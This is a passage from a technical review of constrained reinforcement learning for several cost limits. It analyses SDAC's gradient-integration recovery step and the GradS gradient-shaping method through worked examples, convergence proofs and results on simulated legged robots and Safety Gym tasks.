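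Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this "mean-std" constraint reduces uncertainty rather than risk. Suppose one policy has a cost of 0 or 10 and another has a cost of 4 or 10, each with equal odds. With $\alpha=0.25$, the first scores 11.4 and the second 10.8, even though the second policy's possible costs are the same or higher. The robot experiments used $\alpha=1$, so their limits applied to ordinary expected costs.

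SDAC estimates the mean and the standard deviation with a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of the future cost. For each state and action, the critic outputs 25 equally likely values. Their average estimates the expected cost, and the average of their squares gives the standard deviation.

Critics usually learn from targets that combine the next observed cost with the critic's own prediction of later costs, so errors in the prediction bias the targets. Targets based on the observed costs of a whole episode avoid that bias but are noisy. SDAC blends targets of different lengths into one distribution, and a trace-decay parameter between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the longer ones. In a test with two states, the distance between the critic's distribution and the true one after 25 rounds of training was 2.84 with one-step targets, 0.92 with a trace decay of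 0.9 and 1.11 with a trace decay of 1.

Accurate estimates matter more as the number of costs grows. If each estimate is good enough with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, all of them are good enough with probability 0.73 for three costs and 0.35 for ten. A wrong estimate can make SDAC switch to recovery too late, or leave recovery before every limit is met.

### The recovery problem

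When no permitted step meets every limit, SDAC sets the reward aside and solves a quadratic program:

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_k^{\top}x+\tilde c_k\le0\;\text{ for all }k,$$

$$\tilde c_k=\min\big(\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k,\;c_k+\nu\big),\qquad n_k=\sqrt{b_k^{\top}H^{-1}b_k}.$$

As before, $c_k$ is the current excess of cost $k$ and $b_k$ is its gradient. The threshold $\tilde c_k$ is the reduction in cost $k$ that the program requires. The slack $\nu$ is a small positive number that sets SDAC's target slightly below each limit.

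The other term, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k$, is, to first order, the largest reduction in cost $k$ that any step inside the trust region can achieve. Truncating the threshold at this value limits the required reduction in each cost to what one permitted step could achieve for that cost alone. The edge of the region that satisfies a truncated constraint just touches the trust region.

Demands that are each attainable alone may still be too much together, so the solution $x$ can lie outside the trust region. SDAC then clips it. The policy moves by

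$$\beta x,\qquad\beta=\min\Big(1,\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{x^{\top}Hx}}\Big),$$

which keeps the direction and reduces every demand by the same fraction.

The program also constrains costs that are still within their limits. If a cost is under its limit by more than the slack, its threshold is negative, and the step may raise that cost by at most the distance to the limit minus the slack. Suppose cost 1 in the numerical example were 0.12 over its limit and cost 2 were 0.02 under. CPO's recovery step against cost 1 would push cost 2 over its limit by 0.04. With $\nu=0.01$, the clipped SDAC step is $(-0.085,-0.053)$. It lowers cost 1 by 0.085, compared with 0.10 for CPO's step, but keeps cost 2 about 0.01 under its limit.

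With only one cost, gradient integration gives exactly CPO's recovery step. The update is infeasible only if $c_1>\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_1$, so the required reduction is truncated whenever the update is infeasible. The shortest step that achieves the truncated reduction is the longest permitted step against the cost's gradient.

With several costs, the program has a close link to common descent directions. Take $H$ to be the identity and suppose that every cost is too far over its limit for one step to repair. Every threshold is then truncated, and dividing each constraint by the length of its gradient gives

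$$u_k^{\top}x\le-\sqrt{2\delta},\qquad u_k=\frac{b_k}{\lVert b_k\rVert}.$$

Let $p$ be the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the $u_k$. Averaging the constraints with the weights that produce $p$ gives $p^{\top}x\le-\sqrt{2\delta}$, so $x$ must have length at least $\sqrt{2\delta}/\lVert p\rVert$. The step $-\sqrt{2\delta}\,p/\lVert p\rVert^2$ has exactly that length and satisfies every constraint, because $p^{\top}u_k\ge\lVert p\rVert^2$, so it is the shortest step that does. SDAC therefore moves along $-p$. Among steps of the same length, this one maximizes the smallest cost reduction, with each reduction measured relative to the length of that cost's gradient.

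SDAC solves the program through its dual. The solution has the form $x=-H^{-1}\sum_k\lambda_kb_k$, and the non-negative weights minimise

$$\tfrac12\lambda^{\top}S\lambda-\lambda^{\top}\tilde c,\qquad S_{jk}=b_j^{\top}H^{-1}b_k .$$

The matrix $S$ contains the inner products that determine whether two costs conflict under natural gradient steps, so SDAC measures conflict in the same geometry it uses to update the policy.

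### Two steps to repair two limits

In the numerical example, both costs are 0.05 over their limits and $\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k$ is 0.1. With a slack of 0.01, both thresholds are 0.06, so neither is truncated. The constraints are

$$x_1\le-0.06,\qquad-0.6x_1+0.8x_2\le-0.06,$$

and the shortest step that satisfies them is $(-0.06,-0.12)$, with both weights $\lambda_k$ equal to 0.15. Its length is 0.134. Clipping it to 0.1 gives $(-0.0447,-0.0894)$, which lowers both costs by 0.0447.

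| Update | Change of parameters | Cost 1 over limit | Cost 2 over limit | Total change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Recovery step | (-0.0447, -0.0894) | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | -0.089 |
| Then a second recovery step | (-0.0153, -0.0306) | -0.01 | -0.01 | -0.12 |
| Or then a normal update | (-0.0053, -0.0106) | 0 | 0 | -0.10 |

A second recovery step would need no clipping and would leave both costs 0.01 under their limits, as the slack requires. Under SDAC's rule, however, the second update would be a normal one, because a permitted step can now remove both remaining excesses and the local problem has a solution again. That solution is the best feasible policy. Either way, the repair takes two updates instead of CRPO's four.

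The reward falls during the repair because the recovery program does not include it. No method could avoid this in the example, because the reward gradient equals $1.25\,b_1+0.75\,b_2$, so every step that lowers both costs also lowers the reward.

### Why the units of a cost hardly matter

The first recovery step is the same one that CPO would take after adding the two gradients. The steps match only because the gradients are equal in size and both costs exceed their limits by the same amount. Measuring cost 2 in units one tenth the size turned the summed gradient almost entirely towards cost 2, and a step along it left cost 1 over its limit by 0.103.

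In SDAC, the same change multiplies $b_2$, $c_2$ and $\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_2$ by ten. If the designer multiplies the slack for that cost by ten as well, the constraint becomes

$$-6x_1+8x_2\le-0.6,$$

which describes exactly the same set of steps as before. The solution, the clipped step and the costs in their original units do not change at all.

SDAC as published uses the same slack for every cost, so the invariance is only approximate. With $\nu=0.01$ for both costs, the constraint on cost 2 becomes $-6x_1+8x_2\le-0.51$. The clipped step is then $(-0.048,-0.088)$, which leaves cost 1 over its limit by 0.002 and cost 2 over its limit by 0.009 in its original units. This change is still very small compared with the effect on CPO's summed gradient.

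SDAC's independence from gradient scale comes mostly from its linear constraints, because rescaling both sides of an inequality doesn't change its solutions. The truncation, which Kim and colleagues credit for this independence, removes the remaining dependence on scale. Once a threshold equals $\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k$, the step depends only on the direction of $b_k$, not on the slack or the size of the excess.

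Truncation also keeps a badly violated cost from dominating the step. Suppose cost 2 were 0.5 over its limit, in its original units, while cost 1 was 0.05 over. Without truncation, the program would require a reduction of 0.51 in cost 2, and the clipped step would lower cost 2 by 0.074 but cost 1 by only 0.009. With truncation, the step lowers cost 2 by 0.055 and cost 1 by 0.033, so the worse violation still gets most of the reduction, but no longer almost all of it.

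### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Kim and colleagues states that repeated gradient integration reaches a policy within every limit after finitely many updates. It assumes that

- every $F_k$ is a differentiable and convex function of the policy parameters;
- the gradient of every $F_k$ is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, so it changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved;
- the eigenvalues of $H$ are at least some positive number $h$ at every policy;
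- some policy satisfies $F_k+\nu<d_k$ for all $k$, which is Slater's condition with a margin larger than the slack;
- the trust region size $\delta$ is below a positive constant $E$.

The proof starts from the standard bound for a function with a Lipschitz gradient. For a step $\beta x$,

$$F_k(\theta+\beta x)-F_k(\theta)\;\le\;\beta\,b_k^{\top}x+\frac L2\beta^2\lVert x\rVert^2\;\le\;-\beta\,\tilde c_k+\frac{L}{2h}\beta^2\,x^{\top}Hx .$$

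The term with $\tilde c_k$ is the reduction that the linear approximation promises. The last term is the most that curvature can take back.

Consider first a cost whose threshold is truncated, so that $\tilde c_k=\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k$. Clipping ensures that $\beta\sqrt{x^{\top}Hx}\le\sqrt{2\delta}$, and the bound becomes

$$F_k(\theta+\beta x)-F_k(\theta)\;\le\;\beta\sqrt{2\delta}\,\Big(\frac{L}{2h}\sqrt{x^{\top}Hx}-n_k\Big).$$

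The cost falls if the bracket is negative. A convex cost above $d_k-\nu$ can't have a zero gradient when some policy brings it lower. Let $n_{\min}$ be the smallest value of $n_k$ in this situation. A separate lemma shows that $\sqrt{x^{\top}Hx}\le\kappa\sqrt\delta$ for some constant $\kappa$, so a small enough trust region makes the bracket negative. The cost then keeps falling until its threshold is no longer truncated.

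At that point $c_k+\nu\le\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_k$. Let $n_{\max}$ be the largest value of $n_k$ among such policies. If $\sqrt{2\delta}\,n_{\max}\le\nu$, then $c_k\le0$, so the limit already holds, and the same bound shows that it still holds after the next update. With this much slack, a cost passes below its limit while it is still falling at the full truncated rate, and curvature can't raise it back above the limit.

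Combining the two requirements gives the constant in the appendix:

$$E=\frac12\min\Big(\frac{\nu^2}{2n_{\max}^2},\;4\Big(\frac{h\,n_{\min}}{L\,\kappa}\Big)^2\Big).$$

Conflict between costs enters through $\kappa$. For two costs that are both far over their limits, with $H$ the identity, the unclipped step has length $\sqrt{2\delta}\sqrt{2/(1+\cos\varphi)}$, and so

$$\kappa\ge\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\cos\varphi}} .$$

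If the second term in $E$ is smaller, the permitted trust region shrinks in proportion to $1+\cos\varphi$. Changing the cosine from $-0.6$ to $-0.99$ makes the region 40 times smaller and the steps about six times shorter. A step of a given length also achieves less because the angle between the gradients is wider.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The paper's main text describes $E$ as proportional to the slack, but the appendix formula contains the square of the slack. Halving the slack can therefore cut the permitted $\delta$ to a quarter. That would halve the step length $\sqrt{2\delta}$, so the description would fit the step length.

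Either way, the bound is strict. In the numerical example the costs are linear, so $L=0$ and only the first term matters. With $\nu=0.01$, the theorem requires $\delta\le0.000025$, which limits steps to a length of 0.007, so the repair would take 16 updates. The two-step repair used a trust region 200 times as large as the theorem allows, and it worked because linear costs have no curvature.

The assumption of convex costs is a more serious restriction. It generally fails for neural network policies, and the recovery program can then be empty. In the earlier one-parameter example, the excesses were $0.05+\theta-\theta^2$ and $0.05-\theta$. At $\theta=0$, with a slack of 0.01 and thresholds truncated at 0.1, the program requires both

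$$x\le-0.06\qquad\text{and}\qquad x\ge0.06 .$$

A smaller trust region would reduce both demands but never to zero, so no choice of $\delta$ helps. Kim and colleagues give no rule for this case because their assumptions exclude it.

When every limit is violated, the program should rarely be infeasible for a large network. It is more likely to have a solution but make little progress. For the three gradients nearly 120 degrees apart, each with a third component of 0.01 and a cost 0.05 over its limit, the solution is a step of length 6. Clipped to 0.1, the step lowers each cost by 0.001, so the repair takes 50 updates. That is about the fewest possible for any method with the same trust region.

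The slack setting in the experiments also violates the theorem's strict feasibility assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend making the slack as large as possible while keeping $d_k-\nu$ positive, but they set it equal to the smallest limit, which makes $d_k-\nu$ zero for that limit. For their robots, $\nu$ was 2.5, the limit for both tilting and low body height. Satisfying $F_k+\nu<d_k$ for either constraint would require a negative cost, and their costs are never negative.

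With this setting, $c_k+\nu$ is the current cost for tilting and height, so the recovery step pushes both costs towards zero even if only the foot-timing limit is broken. This builds up a safety margin, but it also adds requirements that may conflict with the repair, and it makes it more likely that the program has no feasible solution when the costs are not convex.

Two smaller gaps remain. First, the proof treats $n_{\min}$, $n_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ as fixed positive numbers throughout training, which is reasonable if the parameters stay in a bounded region but isn't a stated assumption. Second, the theorem covers an unbroken series of recovery steps, while SDAC returns to normal updates as soon as the local problem has a solution. If a normal update overshoots a limit because of curvature, the theorem doesn't rule out repeated switching between recovery steps and normal updates.

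### Is joint repair provably faster?

A guarantee of eventual repair does not show that joint repair is better than repairing one cost at a time. Kim and colleagues compare the two for finitely many states and actions, using natural gradient steps of a fixed size. They adapt the analysis of CRPO and derive the same upper bound on the number of steps for both approaches.

The difference lies in a factor that this limit leaves out. If joint repair gives weight $\lambda_k$ to cost $k$, and $A_k$ is the vector of that cost's advantages, a tighter bound on the repair time is inversely proportional to the average of

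$$\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\big\lVert\sum_k\lambda_kA_k\big\rVert}.$$

Repairing one cost at a time puts all the weight on a single vector. When several vectors point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the denominator smaller and the bound lower. Kim and colleagues show this informally for normally distributed advantages. They acknowledge that real advantages don't follow that distribution, so they don't claim a proof.

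For two unit vectors with equal weights, the ratio is

$$\frac{2}{\lVert u_1+u_2\rVert}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\cos\varphi}},$$

compared with 1 for a single vector. This is the same factor by which repairing two equal violations in turn lengthened the route in the linear example. Their informal argument therefore agrees with the geometry, and it predicts the largest advantage when the costs conflict most. It remains a comparison of upper bounds, and a method with a worse bound can still be faster on a particular problem.

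### Three legged robots

The tests with several costs used simulations of three real robots: the four-legged Mini-Cheetah (MIT) and Laikago (Unitree), and the two-legged Cassie (Agility Robotics). The policy received a random command for forward speed and turning rate. The reward penalised the squared difference between the command and the robot's motion and, slightly, power consumption.

| Cost at each time step | Limit on its average rate |
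|---|---|
| 1 if the body tilts by 15 degrees or more | 0.025 |
| 1 if the centre of mass is too low | 0.025 |
| Share of feet whose contact with the ground does not match a set rhythm | 0.4 |

A robot that fell stayed frozen in that position until the 500-step episode ended, so an early fall could far exceed the first two limits. The foot-timing limit was lenient. A robot that never lifts its feet has a rate of 0.5, and Kim and colleagues say the foot-timing cost is not essential to safety.

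They compared SDAC with CPO, their earlier trust-region method OffTRC, and WCSAC, a Lagrangian method with a distributional critic. They trained each method with five random seeds. SDAC had the highest reward and the fewest violations on all three robots. On average, the second-best method needed 1.93 times as many steps as SDAC to satisfy all the constraints. CPO and OffTRC also met the limits steadily, but more slowly, while WCSAC exceeded them and earned the lowest rewards.

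Factors other than gradient integration could also help explain this result. CPO discards old data after each update, so it needs more steps whatever its recovery rule. SDAC also differs from OffTRC in its critic and in how it estimates the surrogate return and costs. On a Safety Gym task with one cost, both changes mattered. With the new critic alone, the cost settled above its limit. With the new surrogates alone, the cost fell quickly, but the reward was the lowest of the variants.

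In an ablation, Kim and colleagues kept the rest of SDAC but replaced gradient integration with a rule that repaired the costs in a fixed order, tilting first, then height, then foot timing. The fixed-order version took longer to satisfy all the limits and had less stable training curves. This is the most direct evidence that combining the gradients helps. The ablation did not test rules that repair the largest violation first or pick a violated cost at random, and either might do better than a fixed order.

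Kim and colleagues did not report the angles between the cost gradients, so it is unclear whether the advantage came from resolving conflicts. Joint repair saves steps even when the gradients are at right angles, shortening the route by a factor of 1.4 for two equal violations and 1.7 for three. A speed-up of about two therefore doesn't require strong conflict, especially since the comparison methods differed in other ways.

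Kim and colleagues also tested whether well-chosen penalties could replace the limits. They used an automatic search to try 63 sets of weights for subtracting the three costs from Mini-Cheetah's reward, then trained an unconstrained algorithm with the best five. This algorithm had difficulty bringing the height cost under its limit, and the weights that lowered this cost most also gave the lowest reward. SDAC met all three limits. But the search selected weights only for the reward they produced, so a search that also penalised violations might have found better ones.

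SDAC's other headline figure, 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method, comes from four Safety Gym tasks with a single cost. With one cost, gradient integration is the same as CPO's recovery step, so this comparison doesn't test the benefit of combining gradients. The improvement must come from the critic, the surrogates or the stricter risk setting.

### The price of each extra cost

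Every cost adds a gradient and a conjugate gradient computation, which takes a fixed number of backward passes through the policy network. Filling the matrix $S$ then requires an inner product for every pair of costs, so Kim and colleagues give the total as proportional to $K^2$ times the number of policy parameters, where $K$ is the number of costs. Because $S$ is symmetric, 3 costs need 6 distinct inner products and 30 costs need 465.

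The SDAC paper notes that gradient integration may take up little of the training time, since SDAC stops using it once the limits hold, but that it can dominate as the number of costs grows. The dual of the normal update uses the same matrix $S$, so the quadratic term would remain even in a run with no recovery steps. For moderate numbers of costs, this term is probably small, because one inner product takes far less computation than a backward pass over a batch of data.

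With three costs, the total training time was reasonable. Training Mini-Cheetah for three million steps took 8.4 hours with SDAC, 6.5 with OffTRC, 16.4 with WCSAC and 2.0 with CPO. For larger problems, Kim and colleagues suggest using a random subset of the costs in each update or updating the policy less often. But a recovery step that leaves out a satisfied cost could push that cost over its limit.

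### SDAC as a baseline, and a program that is never empty

*LOCU* runs SDAC's official code as a baseline, while its versions of PID multipliers and gradient shaping come from a separate software library. This comparison tests SDAC as a whole, including its critic and its use of old data, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the recovery step without a further ablation.

*LOCU* also describes a different recovery program, which minimises the total amount by which the constraints are exceeded. If that total is a plain sum and the trust region still applies, the program can be written as

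$$\min_{x,\;s\ge0}\;\sum_ks_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_k+b_k^{\top}x\le s_k,\qquad\tfrac12x^{\top}Hx\le\delta .$$

The variables $s_k$ are the violations left after the step. This program always has a solution, since $x=0$ is feasible when the $s_k$ are large enough. A reduced version minimises only the violations that already exist and enforces the other limits strictly. It also always has a solution, because leaving the policy unchanged preserves every limit it currently meets.

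A program that always has a feasible solution can still fail to make progress. In the one-parameter example with opposed slopes, every step between $-0.05$ and $0.05$ leaves the same total violation of 0.1, so not moving is as good as any other solution. Summing the violations also makes the solution depend on the costs' units again. In the two-cost example with the original units, the program gives the same step as SDAC, which leaves both costs 0.005 over their limits. If cost 2 is measured in units one tenth the size, the solution removes cost 2's violation entirely and leaves cost 1 over its limit by 0.011.

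## Dropping redundant and conflicting cost gradients: GradS

Yao and colleagues object that gradient integration, which is part of a trust-region method, is hard to transfer to other kinds of learner. Their method, gradient shaping (GradS), keeps the ordinary Lagrangian update and changes only which cost gradients enter it. At each update, GradS discards costs whose gradients nearly match or oppose another cost's gradient. It then picks one of the remaining costs at random and uses only that cost in the update.

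### Lagrangian methods as choices of weights

Yao and colleagues describe Lagrangian methods for several costs with a single formula. The policy moves in the direction

$$g-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\lambda_kb_k,\qquad w_k\ge0 .$$

The multipliers $\lambda_k$ adapt to the excesses as before, and the methods differ in the extra weights $w_k$. The ordinary method sets every weight to 1. Another rule gives a weight of 1 to one randomly chosen cost and 0 to the others. Yao and colleagues call this rule CRPO, but it is a Lagrangian adaptation of the original CRPO, which has no multipliers. A third rule, Min-Max, gives a weight of 1 to the cost with the largest excess.

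The table below shows the effects of these rules in the numerical example, per unit of step size, with both multipliers at 1 and the reward left out. The last row assumes that GradS treats a cosine of $-0.5$ or lower as a conflict.

| Rule | Weights | Change in cost 1 | Change in cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 and 1 | -0.4 | -0.4 |
| Random or most violated, if it picks cost 1 | 1 and 0 | -1.0 | +0.6 |
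| GradS, if it keeps cost 1 | 0.5 and 0 | -0.5 | +0.3 |

Yao and colleagues concede that averaging the gradients with equal weights should lead to the optimal policy, but they object to what happens during training.

Redundant costs can make the agent over-conservative, giving up far more reward than the limits require. Suppose a designer lists the same cost twice. The two multipliers rise together, so the total penalty grows twice as fast as it would for one. At the optimum, each multiplier settles at half the usual value, so the duplication does no harm. But early in training, the penalty may be so large that the agent learns to avoid the cost before it learns to earn any reward.

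Conflicting costs can instead trap the agent near its starting policy, because moving in either direction increases one of the penalties. A robot with both a minimum and a maximum speed might settle into behaviour that meets neither limit.

### The algorithm

GradS uses the two cosine thresholds mentioned earlier. Two costs conflict if $\cos\varphi\le-\sigma$ and are redundant if $\cos\varphi\ge\kappa$, where the designer chooses $\sigma$ and $\kappa$. Yao and colleagues also define independent costs, for which $-\eta\le\cos\varphi\le\eta$, but the algorithm never uses $\eta$. It keeps any pair that is neither redundant nor conflicting. Each update has five steps:

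1. Shuffle the costs into a random order.
2. Put the first cost into a set $\mathcal{G}$.
3. Go through the other costs in order. Add a cost if its cosine with every member of $\mathcal{G}$ lies between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$, and skip it otherwise.
4. Draw one cost from $\mathcal{G}$, with equal probabilities.
5. Multiply its gradient $\lambda_kb_k$ by $|\mathcal{G}|/K$ and use the result as the cost part of the policy update.

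In Yao and colleagues' driving example, suppose the cosine between the gradients is 0.9 for lane keeping and collision avoidance, $-0.6$ for lane keeping and minimum speed, and $-0.3$ for collision avoidance and minimum speed. Let the thresholds be $\sigma=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.8$. If the shuffle puts collision avoidance first, GradS skips lane keeping but adds minimum speed. It then draws one of the two costs it kept and multiplies that cost's gradient by $2/3$. If lane keeping comes first, GradS skips both other costs and multiplies the lane-keeping gradient by $1/3$.

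The average effect is easy to calculate. Once a cost is in $\mathcal{G}$, GradS draws it with probability $1/|\mathcal{G}|$ and gives it a weight of $|\mathcal{G}|/K$. The set size cancels, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w_k]=\frac{\Pr(k\in\mathcal{G})}{K}.$$

In the driving example, lane keeping enters the set only when it comes first, which happens a third of the time. The other two costs each enter it two thirds of the time. Lane keeping therefore has an average weight of $1/9$, and each of the others has $2/9$. In general, the more conflicts a cost has with other costs, the less weight it gets, even if it is the most important one.

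The factor $|\mathcal{G}|/K$, which Yao and colleagues include for stability, also overcorrects for redundancy. A cost listed once would have a weight of 1. If it is listed twice, equal weights give it a total weight of 2, whereas GradS gives it $1/2$. The multipliers can grow to make up the difference, but this takes time.

Another weakness is that the published algorithm shuffles all the costs, including those already within their limits. Suppose cost 1 in the numerical example is over its limit, while cost 2 is within its limit and has a multiplier of zero. In half of the updates, GradS keeps cost 2 and drops cost 1, so the policy follows only the reward gradient. On average, cost 1 falls only once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 3.2, compared with 0.8 under equal weights. An implementation could avoid this by leaving satisfied costs out of the shuffle.

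The cosines are also uncertain, because the agent estimates each gradient from a limited sample. If the noise in two estimates is independent and as large as the gradients, a true cosine of $-0.6$ will typically appear as about $-0.3$, and GradS would miss the conflict. With a trust-region learner, the plain cosine can also misjudge conflict, as shown earlier.

### Exploration by neglecting a cost

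In the numerical example, the cosine is $-0.6$, so GradS drops one cost at random in every update. Suppose both multipliers stay at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the reward has no effect. Each update then lowers the kept cost by 0.05 and raises the dropped one by 0.03. On average, each cost falls by 0.01 per update, a quarter of the rate with equal weights.

After five updates, the average excess of each cost is zero, but its standard deviation is 0.09, nearly twice the initial excess of 0.05. In one out of eight runs, GradS keeps the same cost in each of the first four updates, which leaves the other cost 0.17 over its limit. SDAC brings both costs within their limits in two updates without raising either.

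When the reward is included, the multipliers also have to grow four times as large, because each cost has an average weight of $1/4$. The multipliers that balance the reward are 5 and 3 instead of 1.25 and 0.75, and they take longer to reach these values with the same multiplier step size.

Yao and colleagues accept this randomness because they want the policy to keep exploring. The earlier one-parameter example, with excesses of $0.05+\theta-\theta^2$ and $0.05-\theta$, illustrates their argument. With equal weights and multipliers, the gradients cancel at $\theta=0$, so the policy never moves towards the safe region. With a step size of 0.1, GradS instead moves $\theta$ by 0.05 in one direction or the other. Beyond $\theta=0.5$, both costs fall as $\theta$ increases, so if a run of such steps takes $\theta$ past that point, every further step leads towards the safe region.

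The same randomness can also take $\theta$ below zero, where cost 2 is higher and no policy is safe. Gradients estimated from samples are already noisy enough to break an exact tie without GradS. The argument therefore depends on how much extra noise a task needs, which probably varies a lot.

Dropping a redundant cost is usually much safer than dropping a conflicting one. With gradients of equal length and $\kappa=0.8$, a step that lowers the kept cost lowers a redundant cost at least 80% as fast. If the two costs conflict, the same step raises the dropped cost. GradS handles both cases the same way, and it draws costs regardless of the size of a violation or the harm it could do. A neglected cost gets a larger multiplier, so GradS takes a longer step when it eventually draws that cost, but it is no more likely to draw it.

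This may be acceptable in a simulator, where a crash only wastes computing time. It is hard to justify for a robot that learns in the real world, because some updates may, by design, leave out collision avoidance in favour of a minimum speed.

### What the convergence theorem says

Yao and colleagues' convergence theorem considers only the costs and leaves out the reward. Let $\hat b_t$ be the cost gradient that GradS uses at update $t$, and let $N_t$ be the number of costs it drops as redundant or conflicting. Let $C$ be the combined cost, $C^*$ its minimum, $\alpha$ the step size, $B$ an upper bound on the length of every cost gradient and $L$ a bound on the curvature. The average over $T$ updates satisfies

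$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat b_t\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{C(\theta_0)-C^*}{\alpha T}+B^2\,\mathbb{E}[N_t]+\frac{\alpha B^2L}{2}.$$

Longer training shrinks the first term and smaller steps shrink the last. The middle term grows with the number of dropped costs and does not go away with more training.

The bound is uninformative once GradS drops an average of one cost per update. The middle term alone is then $B^2$, and $\lVert\hat b_t\rVert^2$ can never exceed $B^2$ because every cost gradient has length at most $B$ and the scaling factor is at most 1. With two costs, the bound becomes uninformative even sooner. Whenever GradS drops one of them, it also halves the other's gradient, so $\lVert\hat b_t\rVert^2$ is at most $B^2/4$. If this happens in a fraction $p$ of the updates, the average of $\lVert\hat b_t\rVert^2$ is at most $B^2(1-0.75p)$, even without the theorem. The middle term is $pB^2$,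 which is larger than this limit once $p$ exceeds $4/7$, or about 57%.

The multipliers do not appear in the bound, so this calculation assumes that $B$ also covers them. But the multipliers may not be bounded, because Yao and colleagues' version of Slater's condition doesn't require any slack.

The left-hand side is also a problem, because Yao and colleagues define $\hat b_t$ as the gradient of the one cost that GradS draws, and the theorem is false under that definition. Suppose each of three costs is half the squared distance from the policy to a different corner of an equilateral triangle whose corners are at distance 1 from its centre. At the centre, the three gradients have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. With $\sigma=0.6$, GradS drops none of them, so the middle term is zero. Small random steps keep the policy near the centre, where the drawn gradient always has length about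 1, yet the bound goes to zero with long enough training and small enough steps. The theorem presumably refers to the gradient averaged over the random draw, which is zero at the centre. Even then, the average cannot be longer than $B$, so the bound still adds no information once GradS drops one cost per update.

Yao and colleagues call the last two terms a "noise ball" and suggest that they help the policy avoid local optima, but an upper bound on the gradient cannot prove this. The theorem also doesn't involve the limits $d_k$, and a policy can have a small cost gradient while still far over a limit.

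### Tests with two and three costs

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. In the Circle tasks, a ball, car or drone earned reward for following a circular path, and in the Goal tasks, a point robot or car had to reach a target. The two-cost versions penalised high speed and, depending on the task, crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle. These costs are likely to be redundant, because a fast robot is more likely to crash or leave the permitted area. The three-cost versions added a penalty for low speed, which is likely to conflict with the penalty for high speed.

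On the Circle tasks, they combined each weighting rule with Lagrangian versions of four standard learners (PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG) and trained every combination with five random seeds. They divided each cost by its limit and reported the largest ratio, so a normalised cost above 1 means the policy broke at least one limit. The table shows reward and normalised cost, averaged over the four learners.

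| Circle task | GradS | Equal weights | One at random | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 costs | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car, 2 costs | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone, 2 costs | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, 3 costs | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car, 3 costs | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
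| Drone, 3 costs | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results because several of the published averages do not match them. The largest discrepancy is the reward for random choice on the three-cost ball task, which the paper lists as 504 instead of 696. On the two-cost ball task, the paper lists a reward of 201 for the most-violated rule, which makes GradS look about 50 points better. The correct average is 251, nearly the same reward as GradS.

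The three-cost tasks provide the best evidence for GradS. With the car, GradS averaged a reward of 197 at a normalised cost of 0.72, while equal weights averaged 22 at a cost of 2.94. GradS beat equal weights on both measures in all three tasks. Random choice got more reward than GradS on every Circle task, but its average cost was between 1.5 and 3.1 times the limit. Random choice is not the original CRPO, so this result isn't evidence against CRPO.

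The evidence that equal weights are too conservative is more mixed in the two-cost tasks. With the drone, equal weights stayed 16% below the limit and earned much less reward than GradS, as the argument about redundancy predicts. With the car, equal weights had a high average cost of 2.05, but only because of SAC, whose cost had a mean of 5.57 and a standard deviation of 12.24. Over the other three learners, equal weights averaged a reward of 177 at a cost of 0.88, compared with 230 at 1.02 for GradS. With the ball, GradS earned only 5% more reward than equal weights, at a slightly higher cost.

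GradS often exceeded a limit too. The results cover 28 combinations of task and learner, including four Goal tasks that used only PPO. GradS had an average normalised cost above 1 in 13 of them, compared with 20 for equal weights, 22 for the most-violated rule and 25 for random choice. The excess was below 10% in 9 of the 13 cases and largest for SAC on the two-cost car task, where the cost was 1.40. Even on the three-cost car task, where GradS averaged 0.72 over all learners, its SAC version averaged 1.18.

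On the Goal tasks, GradS earned much more reward than equal weights in three of the four cases. With two costs, for example, the point robot earned 16.7 with GradS at a cost of 0.84, and 1.5 with equal weights at a cost of 1.03. The fourth result, for the car with three costs, looks unreliable because the paper reports rewards of 2.22 for GradS and $-2.22$ for equal weights, both with a standard deviation of 5.20. One of these entries may be a copying error.

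### Why the filter helps is unclear

With two costs, GradS is almost the same as random choice. Both methods pick one cost at random and use its gradient, but GradS halves that gradient when the two costs' gradients conflict. On the two-cost Circle tasks, GradS had an average cost of 1.04, compared with 2.06 for random choice, although halving a penalty is not an obvious way to reduce violations.

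Yao and colleagues attribute the violations under random choice to an imbalance between types of cost. If there are ten similar speed limits and one boundary limit, random choice picks the boundary in only one of 11 updates on average. GradS would keep one speed limit and the boundary, and pick each about half the time. This is a good argument for filtering when there are many costs, but it can't explain the difference when there are only two. The random-choice baseline may have differed from GradS in some other way, such as how its multipliers adapted.

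With two costs, the cost part of a GradS update also has, on average, the same direction as with equal weights, because both costs are equally likely to pass the filter. Any benefit over equal weights must therefore come from the random variation or the weaker penalty. Running equal weights with the penalty scaled down to match GradS could separate these two effects. With three or more costs, the filter can also change the average direction, as it does in the driving example.

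The scaling test increased the number of costs in the three-cost ball task from 4 to 16. GradS performed about equally well throughout. Equal weights and the most-violated rule struggled to learn a safe policy, while random choice earned high rewards but broke the limits. Yao and colleagues created the additional costs by slightly changing the existing speed thresholds and boundary positions, so most of them were near copies. The test therefore shows that GradS handles redundant costs well, but provides little evidence of how it would handle 16 distinct ones.

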